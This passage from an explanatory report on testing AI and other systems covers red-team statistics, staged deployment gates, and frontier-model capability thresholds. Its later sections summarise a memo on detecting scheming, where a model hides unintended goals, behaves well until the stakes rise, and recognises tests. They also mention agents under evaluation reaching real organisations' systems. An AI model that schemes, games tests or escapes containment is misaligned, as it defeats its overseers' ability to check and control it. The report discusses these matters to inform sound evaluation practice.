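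How much a rare weakness matters depends on who flies the drones. If 500 drones a year stray into the protected zone, one will trigger the weakness by accident about once in 200 years. But a pilot who knows about the weakness and wants to reach the runway will use it every time. The average miss rate is then a poor guide to the risk, and the airport has to know which failures an attacker could find.

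### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military ran a very large test in which it first let the opposing commander act freely, then took away most of that freedom. Congress had ordered the experiment, Millennium Challenge 2002, which combined live troops with computer simulation to assess a concept called rapid decisive operations. More than 13,500 personnel took part at 25 locations, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. In the scenario, set in 2007, an American force, Blue, confronts Red, the forces of a rogue commander on the Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, played the commander.

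Van Riper set out his complaints in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report. The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, as the researcher recounts in The Spokesman-Review. In the game, Van Riper sent his most sensitive messages by courier because Blue could intercept electronic ones. Blue gave him an ultimatum that expired on 27 July, rejected his two attempts to open talks, and did not react when he rehearsed an air attack. He concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, so he struck its fleet first, from the air, from the sea and with missiles.

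The group controlling the exercise ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer who assessed the same attack had found heavier losses, including ships of both types. According to Van Riper, the control group had calculated the losses by working backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue.

The organisers limited Red's play from the start. Red could not begin any significant attack between nine at night and nine in the morning, because Blue had too few staff to operate around the clock. On 28 and 29 July the organisers rewrote these night rules twice. Under the last version, Blue's ground troops could start a fight but Red's could not. Also on 29 July, the exercise director began sending orders for Red's forces to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. The organisers refused to let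 Red use simulated chemical weapons and had its troops surrender two islands. When Blue could not find the Red commander in the simulation, the organisers scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed him. Van Riper wrote that after 29 July Blue no longer faced a thinking enemy who "could win".

General Kernan, who headed the command that ran the experiment, answered him in a press briefing, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Kernan confirmed that Red had sunk the fleet, but blamed this partly on the simulation. The live ships had to stay in set training lanes, and the software put the simulated ships in the same places. This left them within sight of the shore, where the Navy said it would never fight. The staff had also switched off the simulated ships' defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic.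 In a real war, Blue would have waited for chemical contamination to clear, but the experiment had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. Kernan insisted that "we did not preconceive anything", although he wished he had not used the words "free play".

Some of the evidence supports Kernan. He put forward only two of the four main concepts and said the other two needed more work, which would be strange if the test had been rigged to approve them all. Van Riper's own report mentions that a flaw in the simulation helped Red by preventing Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when the naval officer removed every hit by such a missile, he counted only one ship fewer. His count does not settle how the fleet would have done further out at sea with its defences working. The simulation also favoured Blue in places, for example by giving it an interceptor missile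 that was not due until 2008.

Bringing the ships back was defensible, since thousands of troops were waiting and there was more to try out. But nothing that happened after 29 July is good evidence of how Blue would do against a free opponent. The organisers could have recorded the loss of the fleet as a finding, then checked it by running the attack again in simulation with the ships over the horizon and their defences on. Kernan himself described such reruns as an advantage of simulation. According to War on the Rocks, Malcolm Gladwell's book *Blink* (2005) popularised the story. Anderson, who had been on the red team, and Dilegge write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that people who teach wargaming use the exercise as an example of how not to run a game.

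### Two tests for a self-driving car

Testers who deliberately look for failures can still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use if they know how often each situation arises there and how often they create it in testing. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe two tests from the University of Michigan, one of which works this way. They tried both in simulation on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system.

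The Driver Licensing Test is a controlled test with 14 scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing the road. Each scenario has 33 to 84 cases. The testers grade the cases by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision, compared with how hard human drivers brake. They run each case three times. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails the whole test.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. (The paper's introduction gives eight, but its abstract and results give six.) It avoided the pedestrian in all 50 cases at a crosswalk, but failed 26 of the 33 cases in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. In total it failed 224 of 723 cases, or 31%. The testers deliberately included many dangerous encounters, so this figure does not estimate how often it would crash in such encounters on the road. The pass rule is so strict that a car with a one in 1,000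 chance of a collision on each of the 2,169 runs would fail the test about 89% of the time.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps of a simulated town among traffic modelled on real human driving. Crashes are very rare in such traffic, so the testers train the other vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres more often and then correct for this. Suppose a close cut-in naturally happens in one encounter in 10,000, and the testers raise this to one in ten. Cut-ins are now 1,000 times as common, so the testers count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 encounters include 100 cut-ins and 40 crashes, all from cut-ins, the estimated rate is 0.04 crashes per 1,000 encounters. With cut-ins at their natural rate, the testers would need about a million encounters to see 40 crashes.

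In general, let *p*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in ordinary traffic, *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, and *f*(*x*) the probability that it leads to a crash. Then

Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *f*(*x*).

The crash rate in ordinary traffic equals the average crash rate in the test when each crash is weighted by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test. This method, called importance sampling, requires testers to know both probabilities and to give every situation that could cause a crash some chance of appearing in the test.

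Over about 3,500 laps, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, or about once every 330 miles, compared with about once every 330,000 miles for human drivers. To check the simulation, they compared its crash rate for ordinary human traffic (2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile) with Michigan's records (3.00 × 10⁻⁶). They also found a previously unknown fault. If another car edged into a small roundabout at one particular distance, Autoware changed course and then got stuck. A fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed this fault, which the developers have since repaired.

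A human red team cannot correct its results in the same way. Nobody knows how often ordinary users would type a request that a red teamer invented, or how likely the red teamer was to think of it.

### NIST's three kinds of test

Evaluators can learn about a chatbot's ordinary use by watching people use it. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, combined this with two other kinds of test in a pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The pilot covered seven applications from five organisations (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The applications had to discuss television series without spoiling the plot, plan meals around a diet, or plan trips. These tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious ones, with a spoiler, for example, representing private or dangerous information.

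In model testing, evaluators gave the applications a short, fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to get the applications to break their rules by releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. In field testing, people used the applications for their intended task. NIST told its red teamers that their job was to find out whether anyone could induce a violation, while field testing would show what people encounter in regular use. According to NIST's description of the programme, field testing combined with the other two methods can reveal how often an application helps or harms people, and which people it affects.

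NIST published scores for three of the applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk:

| Kind of test | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each application did worst in a different kind of test, and its overall score equals the worst of the three. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from only eight prompts, including requests about a nut allergy and coeliac disease. *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on the scoring method, warns that the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty, and that comparisons between the applications are meaningless because each had a different task. The differences between kinds of test may also be partly noise. They also reflect how the scores are calculated, since those for red teaming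 and field testing include the testers' own impressions, while those for model testing use only the annotators' labels.

Annotators found it difficult to decide whether an application had broken a rule. Their uncalibrated judgements of 508 conversations include 185 violations, 445 cases without one and 111 in which they could not tell. The calibrated judgements include 49 violations and 218 cases without one. Violations make up 18% of those 267 judgements, but this is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because red teamers had tried to cause violations.

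A count of findings is even harder to interpret on its own. At a separate ARIA event in October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems fail in two days, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The number might be high because the systems were fragile or because the researchers were skilled. It also doesn't measure severity, and one grave failure could matter more than 138 trivial ones.

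### When a search finds nothing

Suppose that a red team works on a system for 300 hours without finding a failure. If the team finds failures at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, its probability of finding none in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*). Setting this probability to 0.05 gives the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence:

*λ* = −ln(0.05)/*t* ≈ 3/*t*.

The rule of three also works with hours in place of trials, so for 300 hours the upper limit is about one failure per 100 hours.

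The limit applies to what this team can find with these methods, not to how many failures exist, and it is little reassurance if many people will attack the system. If attackers as good as the red team spend 10,000 hours on it, a rate of one per 100 hours would give them about 100 successes. To show with 95% confidence that those attackers have at most a 5% chance of even one success, the red team would have to search for about 584,000 hours without finding a failure, or about 290 people working full time for a year.

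The rate is also unlikely to be constant. A team that needs 200 hours to learn how a system works has searched for only 100 of its 300 hours, so the limit for a team that already knows the system is three failures per 100 hours. Teams may also try their best ideas first and have few left after 300 hours, but a new team with different ideas could find failures on its first day.

Adding experts can therefore help more than adding hours. Suppose that one expert in 20 has the background to find a certain failure within a day, and the rest would never find it. If the evaluators hire one expert at random, the search has a 95% chance of missing the failure, however long it lasts. If they hire ten for a day each, the chance is still 60%. They would need to hire 59 to bring it below 5%.

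### Three rules for counting a finding

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of how developers and researchers use red teaming, found no consensus on its scope, structure or assessment criteria. The decisions that followed from it also varied. The review argues that offering red teaming as an answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". One remedy is to agree before red teaming begins on what to do if it finds a problem.

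The simplest rule is that any finding blocks deployment. This leaves little room to explain a failure away, and it makes sense if an enemy could use the failure to do great harm. But the verdict depends on how long the team searches. If a team finds one failure per 100 hours on average, the system has about a 90% chance of passing a 10-hour search and less than a 1% chance of passing a 500-hour one. This gives manufacturers a reason to hire a small team for a short time, so whoever sets the rule also has to set the hours and the team's qualifications. Without a minimum level of severity, a long enough search would block almost any complex system.

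Under another rule, a finding becomes a case in the next controlled test. Evaluators can then repeat the case to measure how reliably the system fails and check whether a repair has worked. This rule alone does not prevent deployment in the meantime. Developers may also repair only the case they know about and not closely related ones, so evaluators should keep some variants secret.

Adding discovered failures to a test set also makes the set unrepresentative. Suppose the airport's detector misses 6 drones in 600 randomly chosen flights, or 1%. Pilots in free play then find 40 flights that it always misses, and the evaluators add them to the set. The miss rate rises to 46 in 640, or 7.2%, although the detector has not changed. If the manufacturer then fixes those 40 failures and nothing else, the rate falls to 6 in 640, or 0.94%, but it is still 1% on the original flights.

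The 40 flights also bias comparisons between systems. They are in the set because this detector failed them, so a rival detector with just as many weaknesses elsewhere would look better. Evaluators can avoid both problems by reporting results for the random flights and the 40 failures separately. They can also weight the cases by how common they are, as Liu and colleagues do. If flights like the 40 make up 0.2% of real traffic and the random set contained none, the detector's overall miss rate before the repair was about 1.2%.

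Evaluators can also weigh each finding by its severity and by how many people are likely to encounter it. Suppose a meal planner gives an unsafe recipe half the time when a user describes an allergy in a certain unusual way. If one request in 10,000 contains that description, a million requests will produce about 50 unsafe recipes. Evaluators can compare this risk with others and with the planner's benefits.

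Free play does not supply the figure of one in 10,000. Field testing can, but a small field test leaves a wide range of possible values. If nobody uses the unusual description in 300 field-test requests, the true share could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 5,000 unsafe recipes. And if someone wants the system to fail, its exposure to a weakness can change quickly, as it did for the invented missile QZ5 when a potential enemy developed a stronger obscurant.

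Evaluators can use all three rules if they sort failures by severity before the search begins. A failure that could kill someone, or that an attacker would want to exploit, should block deployment until the developers repair it and the red team searches again, since a repair can create new faults. For less serious failures that mostly happen by accident, evaluators can estimate exposure and accept some of them. They should keep every finding in a separate set for checking later versions.

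### What free play needs in order to be evidence

People often disagree about a finding after free play because nobody had agreed on the rules beforehand. Van Riper did not know about some of Kernan's constraints, and the night rules changed so often that they confused some participants. Some limits are unavoidable, such as Kernan's 36 hours of transport aircraft. Others protect bystanders, which matters because AI systems under test have sometimes reached computers outside the test. The organisers should state all the limits before play starts, so that everyone knows what the opponent is not allowed to try.

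The red team also has to record its effort. A report that a team found nothing means little without the hours it spent, the number of attempts it made and the kinds of approach it tried. NIST asked its red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded, how much effort it took, whether they had changed strategy and whether it was obvious when they had succeeded. If success often wasn't obvious, the testers' own tallies are unreliable, and someone else needs to read the full logs. The team's goal also affects its results. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which reviews the ARIA pilot, describes the aim as producing as many violations as possible. That gives a team a reason to repeat an easy failure instead of looking for a rare and serious one.

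The opponents should be skilled and independent of people who want the system to pass. Millennium Challenge began well. Kernan says he brought in Van Riper for being controversial, and the organisers removed Blue's data from Van Riper's computers so that he knew only what a real enemy might. But they later let Blue's senior adviser decide where Red's chemical weapons were.

Finally, free play needs an umpire with no other job in the exercise. At Millennium Challenge, the same control group had to keep the experiment on schedule and decide how many ships Red had sunk, even though an accurate count could have stopped the experiment. An umpire should work from written rules on what counts as a success. Such rules might also have prevented some of the argument over which trials of the Sergeant York were valid. If the organisers have to restart the play, the umpire should first record the result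 and then mark everything that follows as a separate run.

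## How are the stages of testing ordered, and what lets a system move on?

Testers usually start where a failure can't hurt anyone and move step by step towards ordinary use. Before each new stage, they ask whether the system did well enough in the last one and whether it is safe to try in the next. For example, an airport testing a drone detector would first make sure the software can tell a drone from a gull on video, then pay to fly real drones past it, and only then let its guards rely on it.

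### From component test to full release

The table gives a common order, with criteria that the airport might set for its detector.

| Stage | Question | People at risk | To enter | To leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Can the model tell drones from birds in recorded data? | None | Recordings the developers have never seen | Flags at least 99.5% of drones |
| Simulation | Does it cope with many combinations of weather, birds and flight paths? | None | A simulator that reproduces the results of real flights | Misses at most 1% in each kind of weather |
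| Integrated system test | Do the sensors, model and alarm work together? | Test crew | Known faults repaired, version locked | 299 approaches at a test site without a miss |
| Supervised field trial | Can ordinary guards use it at the airport? | Staff and passengers, with human spotters as a backup | Trained guards and a rule for stopping | Alerts reach the tower in time, with at most two false alarms a week |
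| Limited release | Does it work when the airport relies on it? | Users of one runway, by day | A decision to deploy and a way to bring back the spotters | Six months without a known miss |
| Full release | Does it still work as drones and traffic change? | Everyone using the airport | Success in the limited release | No exit, but written conditions for withdrawal |

The exit criteria mostly concern the detector's results, while the entry criteria concern whether the next stage will be safe and produce useful data. A detector that did very well in simulation still can't enter the integrated test if night flights aren't permitted at the test site.

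Later stages are more realistic, but testers have less control over them and can run fewer trials. A simulator can run a million foggy approaches in a week, though all of them are misleading if the simulated fog is wrong. A field trial has real fog, but perhaps on only three mornings. So a good result in one stage can't replace testing in the next. *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (Wojton, Porter and colleagues, 2019) points out that testers can assume an adult can walk on both asphalt and sand, but need evidence that an autonomous system can handle each surface.

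The airport could add a shadow trial before the supervised one. The detector would run there for a month while the guards worked as before, without seeing its alerts. This would expose it to real weather and real gulls at no extra risk to passengers, but it would not show how guards react to an alert.

In a limited release, the developer can restrict where and when the system runs, how many copies run, or who can use it. OpenAI, for example, first released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations. A limited release is useful as a test only if someone is looking for failures. If no spotters or pilots reported drones, the airport would go six months without a known miss, however bad its detector was.

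### The arithmetic of gates

Suppose a defective detector has a 30% chance of passing each of three gates. If the results at each gate are independent, it has a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of passing all three. A good detector with a 95% chance at each gate has about an 86% chance (0.95³) of passing all three. Adding gates therefore stops more good systems as well as more bad ones.

The 2.7% figure is too low if the gates share a blind spot. If no stage includes tests on foggy nights, a detector that passes the first gate because of this omission will also pass the others. In the worst case, the second and third gates stop no more defective detectors, and 30% of them get through.

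Most sequences probably lie between these extremes. Let *s* be the share of defective systems with a fault that none of the gates can reveal, and let the rest pass each gate independently with probability *r*. The share of defective systems that pass *k* gates is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*ᵏ.

With *s* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.22, a single gate still passes 30% of defective systems, but three gates pass 11%, four times as many as the independent calculation gives. Adding ten more gates of the same kind would not bring the figure below 10%. A new gate helps more if it differs from the old ones, for example if another team runs it at another site with its own data.

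Allowing retries without repairs weakens a sequence of tests just as it weakens a single test. If the manufacturer may retry each failed gate once, and the attempts are independent, a defective detector's chance of passing all three gates rises from 2.7% to about 13%.

When gates are independent, their order affects cost and safety but not which systems pass them all. In a hypothetical programme, 100 detectors, half of them defective, face three gates that cost $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 per detector. The most expensive gate is a field trial at an airport. If the trial comes last, only four or five defective detectors reach the airport and the programme costs about $5.7 million, compared with all 50 and about $10.7 million if it comes first.

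### Drug trials

Medicine has the best-known sequence of stages. A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then applies to the FDA, and may begin trials on people unless the agency objects within 30 days. In phase 1, investigators usually study 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they study up to several hundred patients and look for side effects and signs that the drug works. In phase 3, they usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients.

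By FDA's rough figures, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3. Together, these rates imply that six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. Companies drop some of the others for commercial reasons, not because they failed a test.

Phase 1 often contains smaller gates. In a common design for cancer drugs, three patients receive a dose, and if none of them has a severe reaction, the next three receive a higher one. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the investigators go higher only if none of those three has a severe reaction. Two severe reactions at a dose end the increases. This is a weak test, because a dose that causes severe reactions in 30% of patients has about a 49% chance of passing. But the design limits how many people a bad dose can hurt, since only three to six people take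 each dose before the investigators decide whether to go higher.

Some harms are too rare for any of these phases to detect reliably. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 26% chance of appearing even once among 3,000 patients. Companies and regulators therefore keep watching for harms after approval, in phase 4.

The drug stays the same from phase 1 to phase 3, so the early results still apply and are easier to combine with later ones. Developers of AI systems rarely have this advantage, because they keep changing the system while they test it.

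### Self-driving vehicles in California

California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, then testing without one, and then deployment. A lawyer interviewed in FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* calls this "crawl, walk, run" and contrasts it with less prescriptive rules in at least 26 other states. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase. Heavy trucks, which the state previously barred, need 500,000 miles.

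California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to drive these miles throughout the conditions in which they plan to operate. Truck makers may count up to 400,000 miles from other states if they file the same reports on those miles. Applicants must also report collisions and hard braking, and describe a safety case, a structured argument that links claims about the vehicle's safety to evidence. The DMV approves the application if it is satisfied that the vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury.

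California fixes in advance how much a manufacturer must test, but its deployment rules set no maximum for collisions or hard braking. Officials judge whether the results are good enough, so a strict official and a lenient one could reach different decisions about the same car.

Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no other state will require a specific number of test miles, and cites the objection that so few miles cannot prove safety. The objection is correct about proof, because on the injury figures that Kalra and Paddock used, 50,000 miles without an injury would still be consistent with an injury rate nearly 80 times that of human drivers. But 50,000 miles is enough to find common faults. A fault that appears every 10,000 miles on average has more than a 99% chance of showing up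 in that distance, while one that appears every 500,000 miles has about a 10% chance. Evidence about rare faults therefore has to come from the safety case.

The DMV has also changed what manufacturers must count. They used to report every disengagement, meaning every time someone switched off the automated driving, even as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Manufacturers now report cases in which a test driver took over because the system had malfunctioned or degraded. The old count could also have made testing more dangerous if companies wanted a low number, because drivers could reduce it by waiting a little longer to take over. The new count is accurate only if someone classifies each takeover correctly, and the manufacturer has an interest in how takeovers are classified.

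The DMV can also move a manufacturer back a step by reducing the size of its fleet, its area or its hours, or by ordering it to put a test driver back in the car. To have the restriction lifted, the company must show how it has dealt with the problem. Companies that carry passengers must also meet the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis (Covington, *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment*, 2026).

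The truck rules may be repealed or overridden. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, sued to have the rules repealed days before Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test autonomous trucks. According to Sidley, Congress was also considering a bill in May 2026 that would stop states from restricting automated driving systems whose manufacturers have a safety case. If it passed, California might no longer be able to require the test miles.

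### AI pilots and the X-62A

The US military took AI pilots from a simulator to a real fighter in just over two years. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started Air Combat Evolution, a programme on AI for close combat between aircraft. In August 2020 eight teams entered AI pilots in a tournament of simulated dogfights. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

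This success was more limited than the score suggests. The simulator gave the AI its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to work out from its sensors. The AI also attacked head-on with its gun, which pilots are not allowed to do in training because of the risk of collision. Nobody could tell from the tournament whether the AI would fly safely near another aircraft.

In December 2022 AI pilots began flying the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could control it. Human pilots sat on board and could take over. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones, and finished with head-on passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the pilots on board had never needed to switch off the AI during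 the dogfights.

DARPA did not announce who won. The published results are evidence that the AI could fly near another aircraft without breaking safety rules, but outsiders can't tell from them whether it would win a fight. It was right to establish safety first, because no one can measure combat performance in an aircraft that is too dangerous to fly.

The programme also differed from a drug trial in how often the system changed. Over 21 test flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, so the flights can't count as 21 trials of one system. Such rapid changes were tolerable because the pilots on board could take control if a new version went wrong. The Air Force has since begun modifying more F-16s for tests of this kind.

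### Two proposals for military AI

The Pentagon often describes a technology's maturity by its readiness level, on a scale from 1 (somebody has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has proved itself in operation). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that this scale is not enough for AI. A model could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would keep the staged milestones and add five criteria, each with a minimum standard that the system must meet:

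- Alignment: the system keeps to its commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence: test results, including results under stress, give good reason to trust it.
- Governance: named people are responsible for monitoring it, controlling its versions and shutting it down.
- Data readiness: the training and test data cover the conditions of use.
- Human readiness: the operators have trained with it and know its limits.

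The criteria would catch some problems that a single demonstration misses. A drone's vision model trained only on summer images would score poorly on data readiness for winter, even if its July demonstration went perfectly. However, the five gates are not independent. If the testers have no winter images either, the model may still do well in the trials for justified confidence because it would not be tested on them.

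Browne and Bailey set no numerical thresholds. They concede that deciding how aligned a system must be is partly a value judgement, and that governance checks can turn into box-ticking. They would also let a system deploy in an emergency with one criterion only partly met, provided commanders know about the shortfall. This may be unavoidable in a war, but officials approved the first batch of Sergeant York guns on similar grounds. The proposal would be stronger if it stated who may declare an emergency and when the missing work must be finished. It also needs a trial on a real system, since so far only arguments and invented examples support it.

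*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), a memorandum from the evaluation group Apollo Research, deals mainly with scheming, in which a model pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend and hides this from them. It proposes looking for scheming first during developmental testing, in a controlled environment. Only a model that appeared reliable enough there would enter operational testing, starting with few permissions, unclassified information and a low-stakes job such as automating documents. The testers would then raise the stakes gradually.

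If the model did something suspicious in operational testing, the testers would send the case back to an earlier stage. For example, if a monitoring program flagged an output, they could save the conversation and run thousands of simulations from that point to see what the model might have done next. Traditionally, a system goes back only if it fails an operational test, but here a single odd output would be enough. The testers could investigate it before giving the model access to anything important.

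Small steps limit the damage from a model that misbehaves early. They help less against one that behaves well until the stakes are high, because it would pass every low-stakes gate. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that no existing evaluation can positively show that a model is reliable, and that it is hard to build realistic traps for models that are getting better at recognising tests. They therefore also want testers to attack the restrictions on the model, to see whether these would contain it if it did scheme.

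The memorandum recommends that agencies write acceptable failure rates into the master plan before testing, along with the number of tests, the hours and the testers' access. But it treats these rates as a spectrum, because evaluators cannot yet identify a precise threshold for scheming. A result far outside the spectrum would clearly rule a model out. If the result fell in the middle, the agency and the developer would still have to argue, after seeing it, about whether to rule the model out. Pistillo and Stix would also put the criteria in prototype contracts, so that a company whose model failed them would not get the production contract.

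### When a change sends a system back

When a developer changes a system, a reasonable rule is to repeat testing from the earliest stage whose results the change could affect. If the manufacturer of the airport's detector retrains its model, it has to start again with recorded data that the developers have not seen. If it only moves the alert to another part of the guard's screen, the results from the recordings and test flights still hold, but some guards need to try the new screen.

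Developers would probably put off useful repairs if every update meant repeating every stage. But the risk from unchecked updates adds up, even when each update carries little. If each has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, 50 updates have a 39% chance of introducing at least one. A gate that catches 70% of these faults would reduce the chance that at least one reaches users to 14%.

Under FDA's predetermined change control plans, developers of AI medical devices set the tests and required results for a change before making it. A plan describes the specific changes the developer expects to make, sets out a protocol for each, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. Each protocol covers the data, any retraining, the tests, the results the changed device must achieve and how the update will reach users. FDA reviews the plan together with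 the device.

For example, a company that sells software for detecting diabetic retinopathy might plan to support a second model of camera. Its protocol could require photographs of 500 patients taken with both cameras, and a sensitivity of at least 85% with the new one. The company could release the update without a new submission only if the software met those requirements. If the company also wanted the software to detect glaucoma, it would have to go back to FDA, because the device would have a new purpose.

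This works best for narrow systems, whose developers can foresee most changes and know what each might break. Retraining a general-purpose model could affect its behaviour on thousands of tasks, and a developer would struggle to list them all beforehand, let alone write a test for each.

California decides which changes need a new approval mainly by where and how a vehicle operates. A manufacturer with a deployment permit needs one to add a type of road, a new area or a different vehicle, to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, to change the operating hours, or to remove a restriction such as one on fog. It must also update its safety case and complete another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. The California DMV's list of such changes does not include a new version of the driving software. A company could therefore replace the software in every car without repeating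 an earlier stage, as long as the cars stayed within their permit, while even a modest extension of the service area would require more testing. The DMV regularly collects data on the cars' performance, so it might notice a bad update, but only after the update was in use on the road.

### Making the test itself safe

A test meant to prevent harm can also cause it. In London in March 2006, investigators gave six healthy volunteers an experimental antibody called TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. The dose was a small fraction of what monkeys had tolerated, but all six men suffered organ failure. They all survived. If the investigators had waited a day after dosing the first volunteer, they would probably have harmed only him. European regulators later recommended leaving time between the first people to receive a new drug.

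Evaluators of AI systems should likewise treat the safety of the test as an entry criterion. Tests of hazard ceilings need particular care, because evaluators run them when they don't know how dangerous the system is. These tests have to be safe even if the system turns out to be well above the ceiling. For example, evaluators shouldn't test whether a model can break into computer networks by connecting it to one that it must not break into.

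An AI agent with internet access is already in the field, whatever the evaluators call the stage. Evaluating it can therefore put people at risk, unlike testing at the stages in the first rows of the table. In 2026, agents under evaluation reached the systems of real organisations, and developers paused some of their testing.

Before such a test, evaluators can check that the agent's computer has no working connection to the outside, rather than just instructing the agent not to use one. They can also have a red team try to break out first. Pistillo and Stix add that the red team's result is good evidence only if the team is at least as good at defeating the restrictions as the model could be. Evaluators should also watch the runs as they happen, because reading the logs afterwards is too late to stop a run. One person should have the authority and the means to halt every run at once, and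 should practise doing so before any agent starts.

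## How do AI companies apply thresholds to frontier models?

AI companies describe a dangerous level of capability in words, choose tests that might show when a model is getting close to it, and promise safeguards for any model that reaches it. Many of the tests have numerical thresholds. But people at the company judge, usually without a numerical threshold, whether the model has reached the dangerous level and whether the safeguards are good enough.

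### From a described danger to a release decision

Companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without human intervention.

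Nobody can directly test whether a model could help novices make a biological weapon, because the test would require novices to make one. OpenAI thinks a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it instead tests how well the model solves laboratory problems. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI treats as a warning.

If OpenAI rates a model High, it must sufficiently minimise the risks before deploying it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder.

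A company can still deploy a model that crosses a hazard ceiling, but the decision then depends on its assessment of the safeguards rather than the model. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment if a model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they were above one but the required safeguards were in place.

### Numbers and judgement in one system card

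A system card is the testing report that a company publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results for biology. In the bracketed figures, every refusal counts as a correct answer.

| Level | What the model has to do | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Basis of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 31% | 56% (63%) | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists |
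| High | Correct errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% (45%) | 80th percentile of 19 scientists |
| High | Answer questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63% (90%) | The experts' most common answers |
| High | Correct errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48% (63%) | 80th percentile of 12 scientists |
| Critical | Predict how well variants of a viral shell package | 0.60 | 0.53 | Advice from internal and outside experts |
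| Critical | Predict how mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts |
| Critical | Predict which cells coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 | The same |
| Critical | Predict mutations in a virus that infects bacteria | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 | The same, plus a statistical baseline |

Astra exceeded three of the four High thresholds if refusals count as correct, but only two if they count as wrong. The difference comes from a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, on which Astra answered 38 questions correctly and refused or avoided 16. If OpenAI had discarded those 16, the score would have been 38 out of 44, or 86%, also above the threshold. Counting refusals as correct is the cautious choice when a threshold marks a hazard, because somebody might get the answer with a better prompt.

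OpenAI gives no rule for how many of the four thresholds a model must exceed. As a precaution, it decided to treat Astra as High, and added that laboratory studies with people might change this.

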